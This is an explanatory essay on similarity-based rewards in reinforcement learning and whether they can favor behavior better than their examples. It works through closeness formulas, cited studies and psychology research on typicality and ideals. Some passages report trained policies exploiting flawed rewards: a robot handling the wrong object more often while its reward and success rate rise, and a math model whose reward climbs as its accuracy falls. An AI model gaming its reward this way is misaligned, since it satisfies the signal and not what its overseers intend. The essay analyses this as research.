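# Can rewards based on similarity to preferred examples favor behavior better than the examples?

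## Similarity rewards and what counts as better than the examples

A similarity reward is a training signal for an AI system that rises as the system's behavior gets closer to examples people prefer. Researchers have used such rewards to make a simulated humanoid kneel, to teach simulated agents of different shapes the same sweeping task, and to improve a language model's explanations of exam questions. Since the reward measures resemblance to the examples, it is hard to see how better behavior could score higher than the examples do, and a system trained this way might stay at their level. How serious this concern is depends on the formula for closeness, the kind of example, and what "better" means.

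### Policies, rewards and embeddings

In reinforcement learning, a system observes the state of its surroundings at each step, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is its policy, which *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes as a mapping from state to action. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less than early ones. For a robot arm, the state may be a camera image and the action a small movement of the gripper. A language model's actions are pieces of text, and its reward often comes only once, at the end of an answer.

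In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but no such number exists for kneeling properly or explaining a chemistry question well. Embeddings offer a way to construct one. An embedding is the list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands, by which a neural network represents an image, a text or a stretch of behavior. If the list is treated as the coordinates of a point, training places inputs that are alike in some respect near one another. Which respect depends on how the network was trained. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained a network to match up moments in different videos of the same task, so its embeddings track how far along the task is.

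### Three formulas for closeness

Write x for the embedding of the new behavior and e₁, …, eₙ for the embeddings of the examples. With a single example e, a common reward is the cosine similarity between the two:

r(x) = cos(x, e) = (x · e) / (‖x‖ ‖e‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, used it to train a language model on questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, with a tutor's written explanation as the example for each question. Explanations of exam questions all resemble one another, so raw similarity was high for nearly everything. To correct for this, they subtracted the new text's similarity to an average embedding drawn from the dataset. It follows from the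 formula that the tutor's own explanation no longer gets the highest possible score, because an embedding shifted slightly away from the average explanation would score higher. But such a shift would not necessarily make an explanation better, and there may be no sensible text with that embedding.

With many examples, a designer can average them into one point, a prototype, and reward closeness to that:

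r(x) = −‖x − m‖², where m = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

Zakka and colleagues did this for the sweeping task, in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a marked zone. Their m is the mean embedding of the last frames of all the demonstration videos, and they divide the squared distance by a constant to keep the numbers in a convenient range. A prototype can also be learned. Rajaram and colleagues trained a network to compress a set of preferred performances into one vector, while pushing that vector away from the one for non-preferred performances. They then used cosine similarity to the preferred vector as the reward. They wanted the method to be robust to wrong preference labels, and the policies they trained did about equally well with up to 20% of the labels wrong.

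The remaining option keeps every example and adds up the distances d:

r(x) = −(w₁ d(x, e₁) + … + wₙ d(x, eₙ))

*Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) gives this as the general form behind a family of methods that compare each state a learner reaches with the states in an expert's demonstration. The weights w largely determine how behavior ranks. Suppose the behavior is a jump, the embedding contains only its height, and the examples are jumps of 40 and 60 centimeters. With equal weights of one and squared distances, a 50-centimeter jump scores −200 and a 60-centimeter jump scores −400, even though only the 60-centimeter jump is an example. An equally weighted sum of squared distances always equals the number of examples times the squared distance to their average, plus a constant, so it ranks behavior exactly as the prototype does.

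If all the weight goes on the nearest example instead, as in one of Dong and colleagues' variants, 40 and 60 both score zero, the maximum, and 50 scores −100. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose a compromise for industrial robots. Their reward is exp(−D/τ), where D is the mean squared distance to the k nearest successful end states and τ sets how fast the score falls off. They want a bank of references because a task can have several valid outcomes, such as different acceptable positions for an object, and a single prototype would merge them. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, also compare behavior with its nearest expert neighbors, and apply a logarithm to the average distance so that behavior far from the expert's still gets a usable signal.

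### Cosine similarity and distance

Unlike distance, cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the embeddings. Kulkarni (2026) illustrates this in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* with an example embedded at (1, 0) and a new embedding at (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one, their cosine similarity is 0.8, and the distance between them is about 0.63. Multiplying the new embedding by five gives (4, 3), which leaves the cosine similarity at 0.8 but increases the distance to about 4.24.

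If a designer first rescales every embedding to length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(x, e), so whatever is closer by distance is also closer by cosine similarity. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) bases its argument on this identity, but acknowledges that caution is warranted for embeddings from models trained with the unscaled product x · e.

The rescaling discards the embedding's length, which can indicate how relevant a document is in text search. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, compared scoring rules and found that keeping the length of the document's embedding improved one model's results on a reasoning-heavy benchmark by 72% relative to cosine. This doesn't show that length indicates quality in a reward model, but if it did, cosine similarity wouldn't reflect it, and distance would penalize any behavior whose embedding was longer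 than those of the examples.

### What can serve as an example, and why designers bother

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot policy's own successful attempts from the current round of training as examples, each taken as a whole. It embeds the video of each attempt, groups the successes into clusters, and rewards a failed attempt according to its distance from the nearest cluster center.

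A reward based on an end state constrains the system less than one based on a full demonstration. The last frame of a sweeping video shows where the debris should finish, so a reward for matching it does not tie the system to the demonstrator's path. A reward based on a description does not even require anyone to have performed the task. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) compared images of a simulated humanoid with a short sentence. These approaches can also be combined. RoboCLIP, a system cited in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares the video of a complete attempt with a goal stated in words. "The level of the examples" is fairly clear for a set of performances but much less clear for a sentence.

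Similarity rewards have practical advantages. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that writing a reward by hand is often infeasible for tasks like kneeling, and that collecting enough human judgments to learn one is expensive. Similarity rewards can work from very few examples. Dong and colleagues consider cases with a single demonstration, where training a policy to copy the expert's actions directly tends to be brittle. Similarity rewards also give partial credit, while a pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to an attempt that nearly succeeded and one that made no progress. Fei and colleagues adopted similarity so that they could make use of failed attempts in training. For text, Pappone and colleagues wanted a reward that was cheaper than asking a large language model to judge every answer and less shallow than counting shared words.

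### Better than the average example, better than the best

All of this concerns scores. True quality is how good the behavior is by the standard people care about, whether or not the reward tracks it. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, make the idea exact for learning from demonstrations. They assume a true reward R\* that the learner never sees. The quality J of a performance is the sum of R\* over its steps, with later steps discounted, and the quality of a policy is the sum it achieves on average. They then define two ways of surpassing a set of demonstrations:

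- better than their average: J(policy) > (J(e₁) + … + J(eₙ)) / n
- better than the best of them: J(policy) > max(J(e₁), …, J(eₙ))

A claim that a policy is "better than the demonstrator" may mean only that it beat the average demonstration, which can be much worse than the best one. A policy that reliably reproduced the best demonstration would beat that average but only match the best.

Their experiments contain both cases. Besides their own method, which learns from ranked performances, they ran GAIL, an older imitation method that rewards behavior a classifier cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. GAIL therefore also rewards similarity, though not through an embedding distance. In the Atari game Beam Rider, the demonstrations averaged 1,524 points, the best reached 2,216, and GAIL got 1,778. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the demonstrations averaged 1,029 with a best of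 1,168, and GAIL reached 2,700. GAIL's scores come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate its usual performance. Across all nine tasks, GAIL beat the demonstrations' average in three and the best demonstration only in Hopper.

Such comparisons are easy in simulators and games, where R\* exists and the experimenter has only hidden it. Explanations of exam questions have no R\*. Pappone and colleagues asked three language models to choose between pairs of answers, and the model trained on similarity came out ahead of the alternatives. But the judges were comparing differently trained models, so the result doesn't show whether any of them explains better than the tutors. The same paper lists as a limitation that the quality of the reference explanations bounds the quality of the reward.

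### What a reward favors and what training yields

The Hopper result shows that a policy trained to resemble demonstrations ended up better than all of them, but not that the reward was higher for the better behavior. People who argue about whether examples limit performance often confuse these two claims.

A reward favors behavior better than the examples only if it scores that behavior higher than the examples. Suppose that in the jumping example, higher jumps are better and the robot is rewarded for jumping close to 50 centimeters, the average of the two examples. The reward favors all of the robot's improvement from 20 centimeters to 50, but it is lower at 60 than at 50, and lower still at 70. The robot might end up jumping 70 centimeters anyway, because training was imprecise or because its legs make that height easier. Its policy would then be better than the best example, even though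 the reward favored jumps closer to 50.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why watching the trained policy is a poor way to judge a reward. It produces false negatives when the reward is right but the training algorithm fails to maximize it. It can also produce false positives. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The reward looks correct as long as the policy can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome. *STARC* (2023) similarly objects that this method doesn't separate faults in the reward from faults in the optimization.

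When a method combines similarity with other signals, it is harder to tell what similarity contributes. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, the policy of Fei and colleagues improved from 48.9% success to 99.2%. But a separate success signal gives every successful attempt the full reward of 1, and similarity only grades the failures, always below 1. The gain is therefore weak evidence about what similarity alone would favor.

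A rising success rate can hide a reward that favors the wrong behavior. *CriticHack* (2026) examines rewards computed by models that watch a robot. Such a reward can separate successes from failures, and the policy's success rate can rise during training, while the robot also acts on the wrong object more and more often. Most early failures make little visible progress and score low. Handling the wrong object looks like progress, so it scores higher than those failures, and training reinforces it along with the successes. The paper's remedy is to check how the reward scores the policy's own failures before training starts.

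To check whether the reward has a ceiling, a designer could score behavior known to be better than every example, but designers usually don't have such behavior. Brown and colleagues got theirs by training other policies for longer on the hidden true reward, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

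## The argument that the examples set a ceiling

Even without any behavior better than the examples, a designer can work out from the reward formula which behavior would score highest. The argument for a ceiling does this. It has four premises:

1. The reward falls as behavior moves away from the examples or from their center.
2. The distance registers every respect in which behavior can be better.
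3. The center is no better than the examples.
4. Nothing else in training rewards quality.

If all four hold, the center or one of the examples scores highest. Anything better lies some distance away and scores lower, and no other part of training makes up for the lower score. So training never favors behavior better than the examples.

Researchers who study learning from demonstrations have long made similar arguments. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, argue that methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations usually look for one under which the demonstrator appears near-optimal, so a policy trained on that reward can't do much better than the demonstrator. These methods don't use embedding distance, but they lead to the same limit. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going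 Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, state premise 4 explicitly, saying that imitation has a performance "ceiling" if the learner has no true reward or other correcting signal.

### A case with two scores

Suppose a behavior's embedding has only two coordinates, a quality score and a style score, and only quality affects how good the behavior is. The examples are (6, 1), (7, −1) and (8, 0), so their center is (7, 0). The table gives the reward under three of the closeness formulas: minus the squared distance to the center, minus the squared distance to the nearest example, and cosine similarity to the center.

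| Behavior | Distance to center | Distance to nearest example | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0), the center | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (8, 0), the best example | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (7, −1), an example | −1 | 0 | 0.990 |
| (6, 1), the worst example | −2 | 0 | 0.986 |
| (9, 0), better than every example | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| (5, 0), worse than every example | −4 | −2 | 1 |

Under squared distance to the center, (9, 0) and (5, 0) both score −4. An improvement of two points gets the same reward as a decline of two points because squaring the difference from 7 removes its sign. The reward therefore pushes a policy at 9 down toward 7 as strongly as it pushes a policy at 5 up. The best example also scores lower than the center, so this reward would make a policy that had already reached 8 worse.

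The nearest-example formula doesn't penalize the best example, but it gives the worst one the same score. It ranks (9, 0) above (5, 0) only because the example nearest to (5, 0) has a different style. If the worst example were (6, 0), then (9, 0) and (5, 0) would tie again.

Cosine similarity gives (5, 0), (7, 0) and (9, 0) the same maximum score because they point in the same direction and differ only in length. Premise 1 is false here, since behavior can move away from the center without losing reward. This removes the penalty on improvement but provides no incentive to improve. For behavior with a style score of 1, cosine similarity does rise with quality, from 0.981 at (5, 1) to 0.994 at (9, 1), because the same difference in style makes a smaller angle when the quality score is higher. But (5, 0) still scores higher than (9, 1), even though its quality is four points lower and the one-point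 difference in style is irrelevant.

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, none labeled as quality. The case shows what happens if quality is one direction in the embedding and the formula treats it like any other.

### What follows about the policy

The argument shows only that the highest-scoring behavior is no better than the examples. Some better behavior can still outscore all of them. If the examples are instead (8, 3) and (6, −3), the center is still (7, 0), but both examples now score −10 because of their unusual style, while (9, 0) still scores −4. A policy that started near (8, 3) could earn more reward by moving to (9, 0), and would then earn still more by dropping to (7, 0). The ceiling applies to the behavior that training eventually leads to, so it may not affect a policy whose designer stops training early.

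A policy can outperform its examples even if the reward does not favor doing so. The jumping robot, for instance, could overshoot its target height. This can also happen less accidentally when the examples come from many sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study language models trained only to mimic simulated experts who each know part of a body of facts. They identify three ways such a model can surpass its sources, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization, and find that diversity in the data helps. These models learn by predicting text rather than from an embedding distance, so the work shows only that a model can surpass its examples when its training objective gives it no incentive to do so.

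The ceiling may not matter for a policy that performs far below its examples. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 1,000 hard mathematics problems, using solutions by the much stronger model DeepSeek R1 as examples. They split each solution into steps and had the small model write the next step. The reward was 2M/T, where M is the amount of text that matches between the small model's step and DeepSeek R1's, and T is the combined length of the two. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical text.

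Step-by-step similarity training raised the model's average over four competition-level benchmarks from 24.6% to 27.6%. Rewarding only correct final answers left it at 24.5%, probably because the model solved too few of these problems to learn much from its successes. Comparing whole solutions instead of single steps gave 25.9%. When Deng and colleagues followed the step-by-step similarity training with a phase that rewarded only correctness, the average reached 28.3%. The similarity reward has a ceiling because no step can score higher than R1's own wording, but the model was far below R1's level.

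### How the first three premises can fail

Premise 1, that the reward falls with distance from the examples, is false if the formula gives its top score to something other than the examples. Pappone and colleagues did this by subtracting similarity to an average explanation. Penalizing similarity to rejected examples has the same effect.

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the example only to decide what to check. Its reward model for image descriptions receives the image, a reference caption and the new caption. It looks for facts that the new caption leaves out and for claims that contradict the reference, and it counts a fault only if the image confirms it. Suppose an image contains ten facts and the reference mentions two of them, picked at random. A caption with five correct facts covers both with probability 5/10 × 4/9, or about 22%. The probability rises to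 62% with eight correct facts and 100% with all ten. The best caption under this reward is therefore a complete one, even if the reference is short.

This depends on the facts being a random selection. People and models that write captions tend to mention the same conspicuous things, and a policy could learn to mention only those. Some evidence suggests that it learns to cover more. Lu and colleagues trained one captioner, had it write new references, and trained a second captioner on those references from the same starting point as the first. The second surpassed the model that wrote its references, averaging 83.5 on the CapMAS benchmark against 81.5. On another benchmark, DecapBench, it scored only slightly higher, 73.7 to 73.3.

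Premise 2 is that the distance measures every respect in which behavior can be better. If it misses one, improvement in that respect neither lowers nor raises the reward. Deng and colleagues left such a gap on purpose. Their model reasons privately before writing each step, and the reward compares only the step with R1's, so the model can reason differently from R1, or better, without a penalty.

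A reward based on distance from the examples may also depend in large part on differences that nobody cares about, like the style score above. Many questions have several good answers, and a reward for resembling one of them marks down the others. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes the related point that a model can earn as much reward as the demonstrator without matching the demonstrator's distribution of answers.

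Premise 3 holds in the two-score case, where the center has a quality of 7 and the best example has a quality of 8. It must hold there because quality is one of the coordinates, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The premise can fail when the examples have different faults that cancel out, as when two throws miss a target on opposite sides.

### Adding a reward for quality

Premise 4, that nothing else in training rewards quality, is false for many systems in use. A common design is a weighted sum of a similarity reward and a task reward. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to move, combines a reward for matching a reference motion with a reward for achieving a task.

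A second term that rewards quality raises the ceiling, but it needs enough weight to raise it above the best example. In the two-score case, let the reward be λq − (q − 7)² − s², where q is quality, s is style and λ is the weight on quality. The highest-scoring behavior then has a quality of 7 + λ/2. With λ = 1 that is 7.5, which is still worse than the best example. With λ = 2 it is 8, which equals the best example, and with λ = 4 it is 9.

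Suppose instead that a pass-or-fail check gives the same bonus to every behavior with a quality of at least 8.5. If the bonus exceeds 2.25, the squared distance from 7 to 8.5, the highest-reward behavior has a quality of exactly 8.5. It goes no higher because, among the behaviors that pass, the one closest to the center has the highest similarity reward. A correctness check can thus lead a policy to correct solutions even when the examples are wrong. But if some correct solutions are clearer or shorter than others, the similarity term still pulls the policy toward the examples' level of clarity and brevity. The robot method of Fei and colleagues avoids this because its reward for successes doesn't depend on similarity.

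In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) use a mixed reward to train small language models to solve mathematics problems with a calculator. A correct final answer has the most weight, followed by proper use of the calculator and an orderly process, and similarity to a reference solution has the least. Similarity counts only if the answer is correct or the calculator use is good enough. They argue that without this condition, similarity could reinforce text that looks like a solution even when the computation is wrong.

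They tested the parts of the reward on 1,319 grade-school word problems. The full reward gave 85.96% accuracy, and removing the similarity term reduced this to 84.12%, a difference of about 24 problems. Rewarding only correct answers gave 82.35%. Removing the conditions on when the secondary rewards count gave 82.95%, which is worse than leaving similarity out. This fits their worry, but the conditions also govern the rewards for calculator use, so the drop can't be attributed to similarity alone. Similarity seems to help modestly here, and most of the improvement over the model's 79.06% before reinforcement learning comes from the other terms.

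Rewarding similarity can also help a policy find behavior that the quality term already favors. In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to drive a simulated race car, with progress along the track as the main reward. One version added a penalty for leaving the average path of a professional driver's laps. The penalty depends on the car's position across the track, not its speed, so the agent could follow the human line but drive it faster.

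Averaged over four versions of the car, the agent's lap time was 96.42 seconds with the penalty and 96.69 without it. On the standard version, the agent's best lap was 96.33 seconds, about two seconds faster than the professional's 98.38. The agent with the penalty also collected slightly more total reward, even though the penalty can only lower the total. The agent without it must therefore have missed a line that would have earned it more reward. Subosits and colleagues conclude that the human line is slightly better than the one the agent finds by itself.

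Potential-based shaping lets similarity guide learning without changing which policy is best. It rewards the agent for changes in closeness to the demonstration instead of for closeness itself. If Φ(s) is how close state s is to the demonstration, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. The agent gains when it approaches the demonstration and loses that gain when it moves away. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent's actions can't affect. *D-Shape* (2022) uses this method to steer a learner toward a demonstration while the task reward alone determines the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the guarantee requires a task that runs forever or ends in a state the agent can't leave. It also cites work showing that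 a method for converting arbitrary rewards into this form can change the best policy.

The extra term doesn't have to measure quality directly. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025) combines imitation with a curiosity bonus for states that deviate from the demonstrations, and reports scores above the expert's in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. In many games, reaching new states goes along with making progress. Where it doesn't, the bonus would reward difference from the demonstrations, which is no better a measure of quality than similarity to them.

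Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis let the learner compare its own performance with the expert's and rely on whichever is better. They report up to 130% higher returns than a standard learner without expert guidance. That figure measures the benefit of having an expert, not how far the learner surpassed one.

### Prototype Entropy Alignment

*Prototype Entropy Alignment* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares rewards for similarity, for correctness and for both combined on the same models. Its similarity reward depends on where the model was uncertain while writing a solution, not on the solution's content. Entropy, the measure of this uncertainty, is zero if the model gives one next token (a word or piece of a word) all the probability and high if many tokens are about equally likely. The idea is that good reasoning has peaks of uncertainty where a decision is needed.

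To build the prototypes, the researchers had two larger models write many solutions to each problem. They kept the problems that the models solved sometimes but not too often. From the solutions to these problems, they selected those that a separate quality model, ArmoRM, scored highest, with further checks by GPT-5 and by people. They then divided each solution into ten equal parts and recorded what share of its highest-entropy tokens (the top 20%) fell into each part, which gave a list of ten numbers per solution. They grouped these lists into 15 clusters and averaged each cluster to get a prototype.

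During training, a new solution gets one of three rewards:

- If its pattern is close to a prototype, it earns that prototype's average quality score.
- If its pattern is far from every prototype but ArmoRM rates the solution highly, it earns a fixed bonus, and its pattern goes into a pool from which the prototypes are periodically recomputed.
- Otherwise it receives a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest prototype.

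The table gives accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | Prototypes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.0 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 47.1 | 46.9 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 35.7 |

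Prototypes alone helped little for the two Qwen2.5 models, which had no special training in long reasoning. On AMC23, an easier competition, they made both models slightly worse, reducing the 7B model from 42.3 to 40.3. Prototypes helped the other two models, which had already learned to reason at length, more than correctness did. Pan and colleagues suggest that the reward can only refine a reasoning structure the model already has. Combining prototypes with correctness worked better than correctness alone for all four models on all three mathematics benchmarks, though sometimes by as little as 0.2 points.

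These results are clearer evidence against premise 4 than for similarity. Even the "prototypes only" reward includes judgments of quality, because ArmoRM scores the prototypes and determines which unusual solutions earn the bonus. The results also omit the accuracy of the larger models that wrote the examples, so they can't show whether any trained model did better than its examples.

The most informative result for the ceiling argument comes from a version with fixed prototypes, which couldn't take in new patterns. During training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The 7B model ended at 9.1% on AIME, compared with 11.9% when the prototypes were updated and 11.0% before any training. (On a general reasoning benchmark the reported gap is far larger, 21.3 to 65.8, but elsewhere the paper gives 31.8 for what appears to be the same updated model.) The difference on AIME is small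 in absolute terms, but the rising reward shows that the policy was succeeding at what it was trained to do. Ten numbers about where uncertainty falls don't measure whether the answer is right, so a wrong solution with the right pattern scores as well as a correct one. When premise 2 fails this badly, the quality of the examples sets neither a floor nor a ceiling on the policy's performance.

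## Typical members, ideal members and good examples in human categories

The ceiling argument applies to examples that a person has to choose. Someone asked for good examples of kneeling might pick the most ordinary poses or the most perfect ones, and a system held at the level of its examples falls further short of the best pose if they are ordinary. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly with everyday categories such as birds, tools and diet foods. They distinguish a member's typicality, which is how representative of the category people judge it to be, from its closeness to an ideal, which is the feature value that best serves the category's purpose.

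### The evidence for typicality

People consider some members of a category better examples of it than others. American students, for instance, rate a robin as a better example of a bird than an ostrich or a penguin. *Ideals Aren't Always Typical* (Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel, 2006) describes how such ratings predict much other behavior. People are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is. When listing members of a category, they name typical ones sooner, and they learn a new category faster if they meet typical members early.

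Typicality also affects what people infer. Rips (1975) asked people to imagine an island where one species had a contagious disease, and to estimate how many animals of other species had it. When sparrows had the disease, people estimated that 32% of geese did too, but when eagles had it, they estimated 17%. Sparrows and eagles are about equally similar to geese, so similarity to geese can't explain the gap. Sparrows are simply the more typical birds, according to Rein, Goldwater and Markman, in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*

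Rosch and Mervis (1975) explained typicality by family resemblance, meaning how similar a member is on average to the other members. Dogs are more typical mammals than dolphins because dogs share more features with other mammals. On this account, a member is more typical the closer it is to the category's central tendency, the average or most common feature values of its members.

Robins are also more familiar than ostriches, so familiarity could produce some of these effects. Posner and Keele (1968) avoided the problem with patterns of dots that nobody had seen before. In experiments of this kind, the researcher scatters dots at random to make a prototype, then shifts them to make the members of the category. People study only the shifted patterns, but afterwards they readily classify the prototype too.

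In one experiment in *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences* (Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman, 2020), 57 people learned two categories of dot patterns and then sorted ten new patterns, which ranged from heavily distorted ones to the two prototypes. Each of the four steps toward the prototype made classification about 32 milliseconds faster. People therefore classified the prototypes about 130 milliseconds faster than the most distorted patterns, which took just under a second.

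### The prototype model and the exemplar model

Psychologists have two main models of how people arrive at these judgments. Both place the members of a category as points in a space where closer points stand for more similar members. The space resembles an embedding, except that researchers construct it from people's judgments of similarity. Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, give formulas for the typicality T of an item x:

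- prototype model: T(x) = exp(−d(x, m)), where m is the average of all members
- exemplar model: T(x) = exp(−d(x, e₁)) + … + exp(−d(x, eₙ)), where e₁ to eₙ are the members a person remembers

The distance d gives more weight to the features people attend to. Another constant controls how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.

The prototype model ranks items in the same order as a reward for closeness to the average, as long as both use the same distance measure. In the exemplar model, similarity falls exponentially with distance, so members close to the new item count much more than distant ones.

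Suppose a person knows three diet foods, with 20, 50 and 80 calories per serving, and a difference of 30 calories counts as a distance of 1. The models then give these scores:

| Calories in the food | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 80 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

Under both models, a food scores lower the farther it is from the center, 50 calories. A food with no calories therefore ties with one that has 100, though the calorie-free food is clearly better for someone on a diet. The two-score case produced the same kind of tie.

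The exemplar model can give its highest scores away from a category's center. If a category consists of two groups that are far apart, items in the empty middle score lower than items in either group. But an item beyond the outermost member always scores lower than that member, because it is farther from every member of the category. Under either model, then, a food with fewer calories than any the person knows can't score higher than the lowest-calorie food they know.

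### Ideals

People consider a food a better example of "foods to eat on a diet" the fewer calories it has, and the ideal is zero, which few foods reach. Barsalou (1983, 1985) drew attention to categories like this. Many are ad hoc, meaning that people put them together for a purpose, as with things to rescue from a burning house. Their members may have little in common apart from serving that purpose, so the average member isn't much of a guide to which one is best.

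Barsalou (1985) compared several explanations of typicality, including family resemblance, closeness to an ideal, and how often people encounter something as a member of the category. Barsalou chose an ideal for each category, such as having few calories, and had people rate every member on it. He then used regression to test which measures predicted people's ratings of how good an example each member was. In ordinary categories such as birds, family resemblance was the strongest predictor. In goal-derived categories, closeness to the ideal predicted the ratings and family resemblance did not.

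But ideals also matter in some ordinary categories, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. For example, people tend to consider the most nutritious vegetables better examples of vegetables, along with those that have the strongest family resemblance.

Such correlations can't show that a category's purpose causes people to use ideals, because goal-derived categories differ from ordinary ones in many ways. Barsalou therefore ran an experiment that kept the members the same and changed only the label. Rein and colleagues repeated it with 65 students, who learned to tell apart two groups of teachers by their spare-time activities. Everyone in one group jogged and everyone in the other read the newspaper, some daily, some weekly and some monthly. Each teacher also did one to three other activities common in their group.

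Half of the students learned that these were physical education teachers and current events teachers. They rated the teachers who jogged or read the newspaper more often as better examples. The other students learned that the same people taught programming languages called P and Q. Their ratings depended mainly on how many common activities a teacher had, and the frequency of jogging or reading made no overall difference. Common activities also raised the first group's ratings, but less strongly.

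A similarity reward can't make this distinction from the examples alone. The average of the nine joggers is the same point whether they teach physical education or programming. People could use more than the average because they knew from the label what the category was for.

Knowledge of a subject can have a similar effect. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked people how good various trees were as examples of a tree. Experts, including landscapers and park maintenance workers, relied on ideals such as height, while novices relied on familiarity. Burnett and colleagues (2005) found that expert fishermen judged freshwater fish by desirability rather than closeness to the average fish. Rein and colleagues cite work in which Maya people with extensive knowledge of local wildlife considered the turkey the best example of a bird. The turkey is large, has obvious markings and provides plenty of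 food.

These findings suggest that experts would supply better examples than novices, but only by the experts' own standards. A landscaper may value a tree's height, while somebody with a small garden may find it a nuisance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes that people from different cultural groups have different ideals for trees.

### A direction instead of a center

An ideal is often an extreme that no member reaches, so a model of it needs a direction in which members improve. Voorspoels and colleagues propose such a model. If v is a vector that points in the ideal direction, the typicality of x is its position along that direction:

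T(x) = (x · v) / ‖v‖

In the diet-food case, v points toward fewer calories, so the food with no calories ranks first, followed by those with 20, 50, 80 and 100. In the two-score case, with v = (1, 0), the best example at (8, 0) scores 8 and the better behavior at (9, 0) scores 9. If the formula were used as a reward, the reward would therefore not be capped at the level of the examples, and any improvement in the direction v would increase it.

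The formula multiplies the cosine similarity of x and v by the length of x. It therefore gives different scores to (7, 0) and (9, 0), which tied under cosine similarity alone.

Voorspoels and colleagues tested the three models on 21 categories. Eleven were ordinary ones, such as fish, clothes and musical instruments, and ten were ad hoc, such as wedding gifts and things to take to the beach. Between 28 and 30 people rated each member from 1 to 20 on how good an example it was. For the ordinary categories, the researchers constructed the spaces from ratings of how similar pairs of members were. For the ad hoc categories, they had 60 people sort the members into piles instead, because it makes little sense to ask how similar tissues are to candy.

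Nine of the eleven ordinary categories gave consistent results across spaces with different numbers of dimensions. The exemplar model was best for eight of these, and the ideal-direction model was best for birds. (The paper's discussion names fish as the exception, apparently by mistake.) Nine of the ten ad hoc categories also gave consistent results, and the ideal-direction model was best for seven of these. The exceptions were hunting weapons, which may be an established category by now, and things used to bake an apple pie, which none of the models explained well.

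This is good evidence that ideals shape people's judgments, but it doesn't give designers a ready-made reward. The researchers didn't know v in advance, so the model has to estimate it from the ratings, as the direction in which members become better examples. A set of examples that people have only marked as preferred doesn't rank them against each other. In the diet-food case, the calorie counts 20, 50 and 80 could equally well belong to a category where more calories are better, such as food for a polar expedition.

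The model also assumes that members keep improving in the same direction without limit. That works for calories, which can't go below zero, but would be a poor assumption for the force of a robot's grip. A designer could get v right for the range the examples cover and still reward harmful behavior beyond it.

### "Which is a better example?" and "which is more typical?"

Most of the researchers discussed so far treated a good example and a typical member as the same thing. The study of tree experts is titled *Tall is typical*, although its participants rated how good an example each tree was. Kittur and colleagues suspected that asking how typical a member is and asking how good an example it is measure different things, and tested this with 90 students at the University of California, Los Angeles.

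The students saw figures made of a partly overlapping octagon and square. A single relation between the shapes determined the category. For some students the relation was size, so a figure might belong to category A if the octagon was larger than the square and to category B if it was smaller. For others it was which shape was darker. The students learned the categories by guessing and getting feedback after each answer. They went through at least 200 figures and continued until they got 12 in a row right. During this phase the sizes and shades varied only within a limited range.

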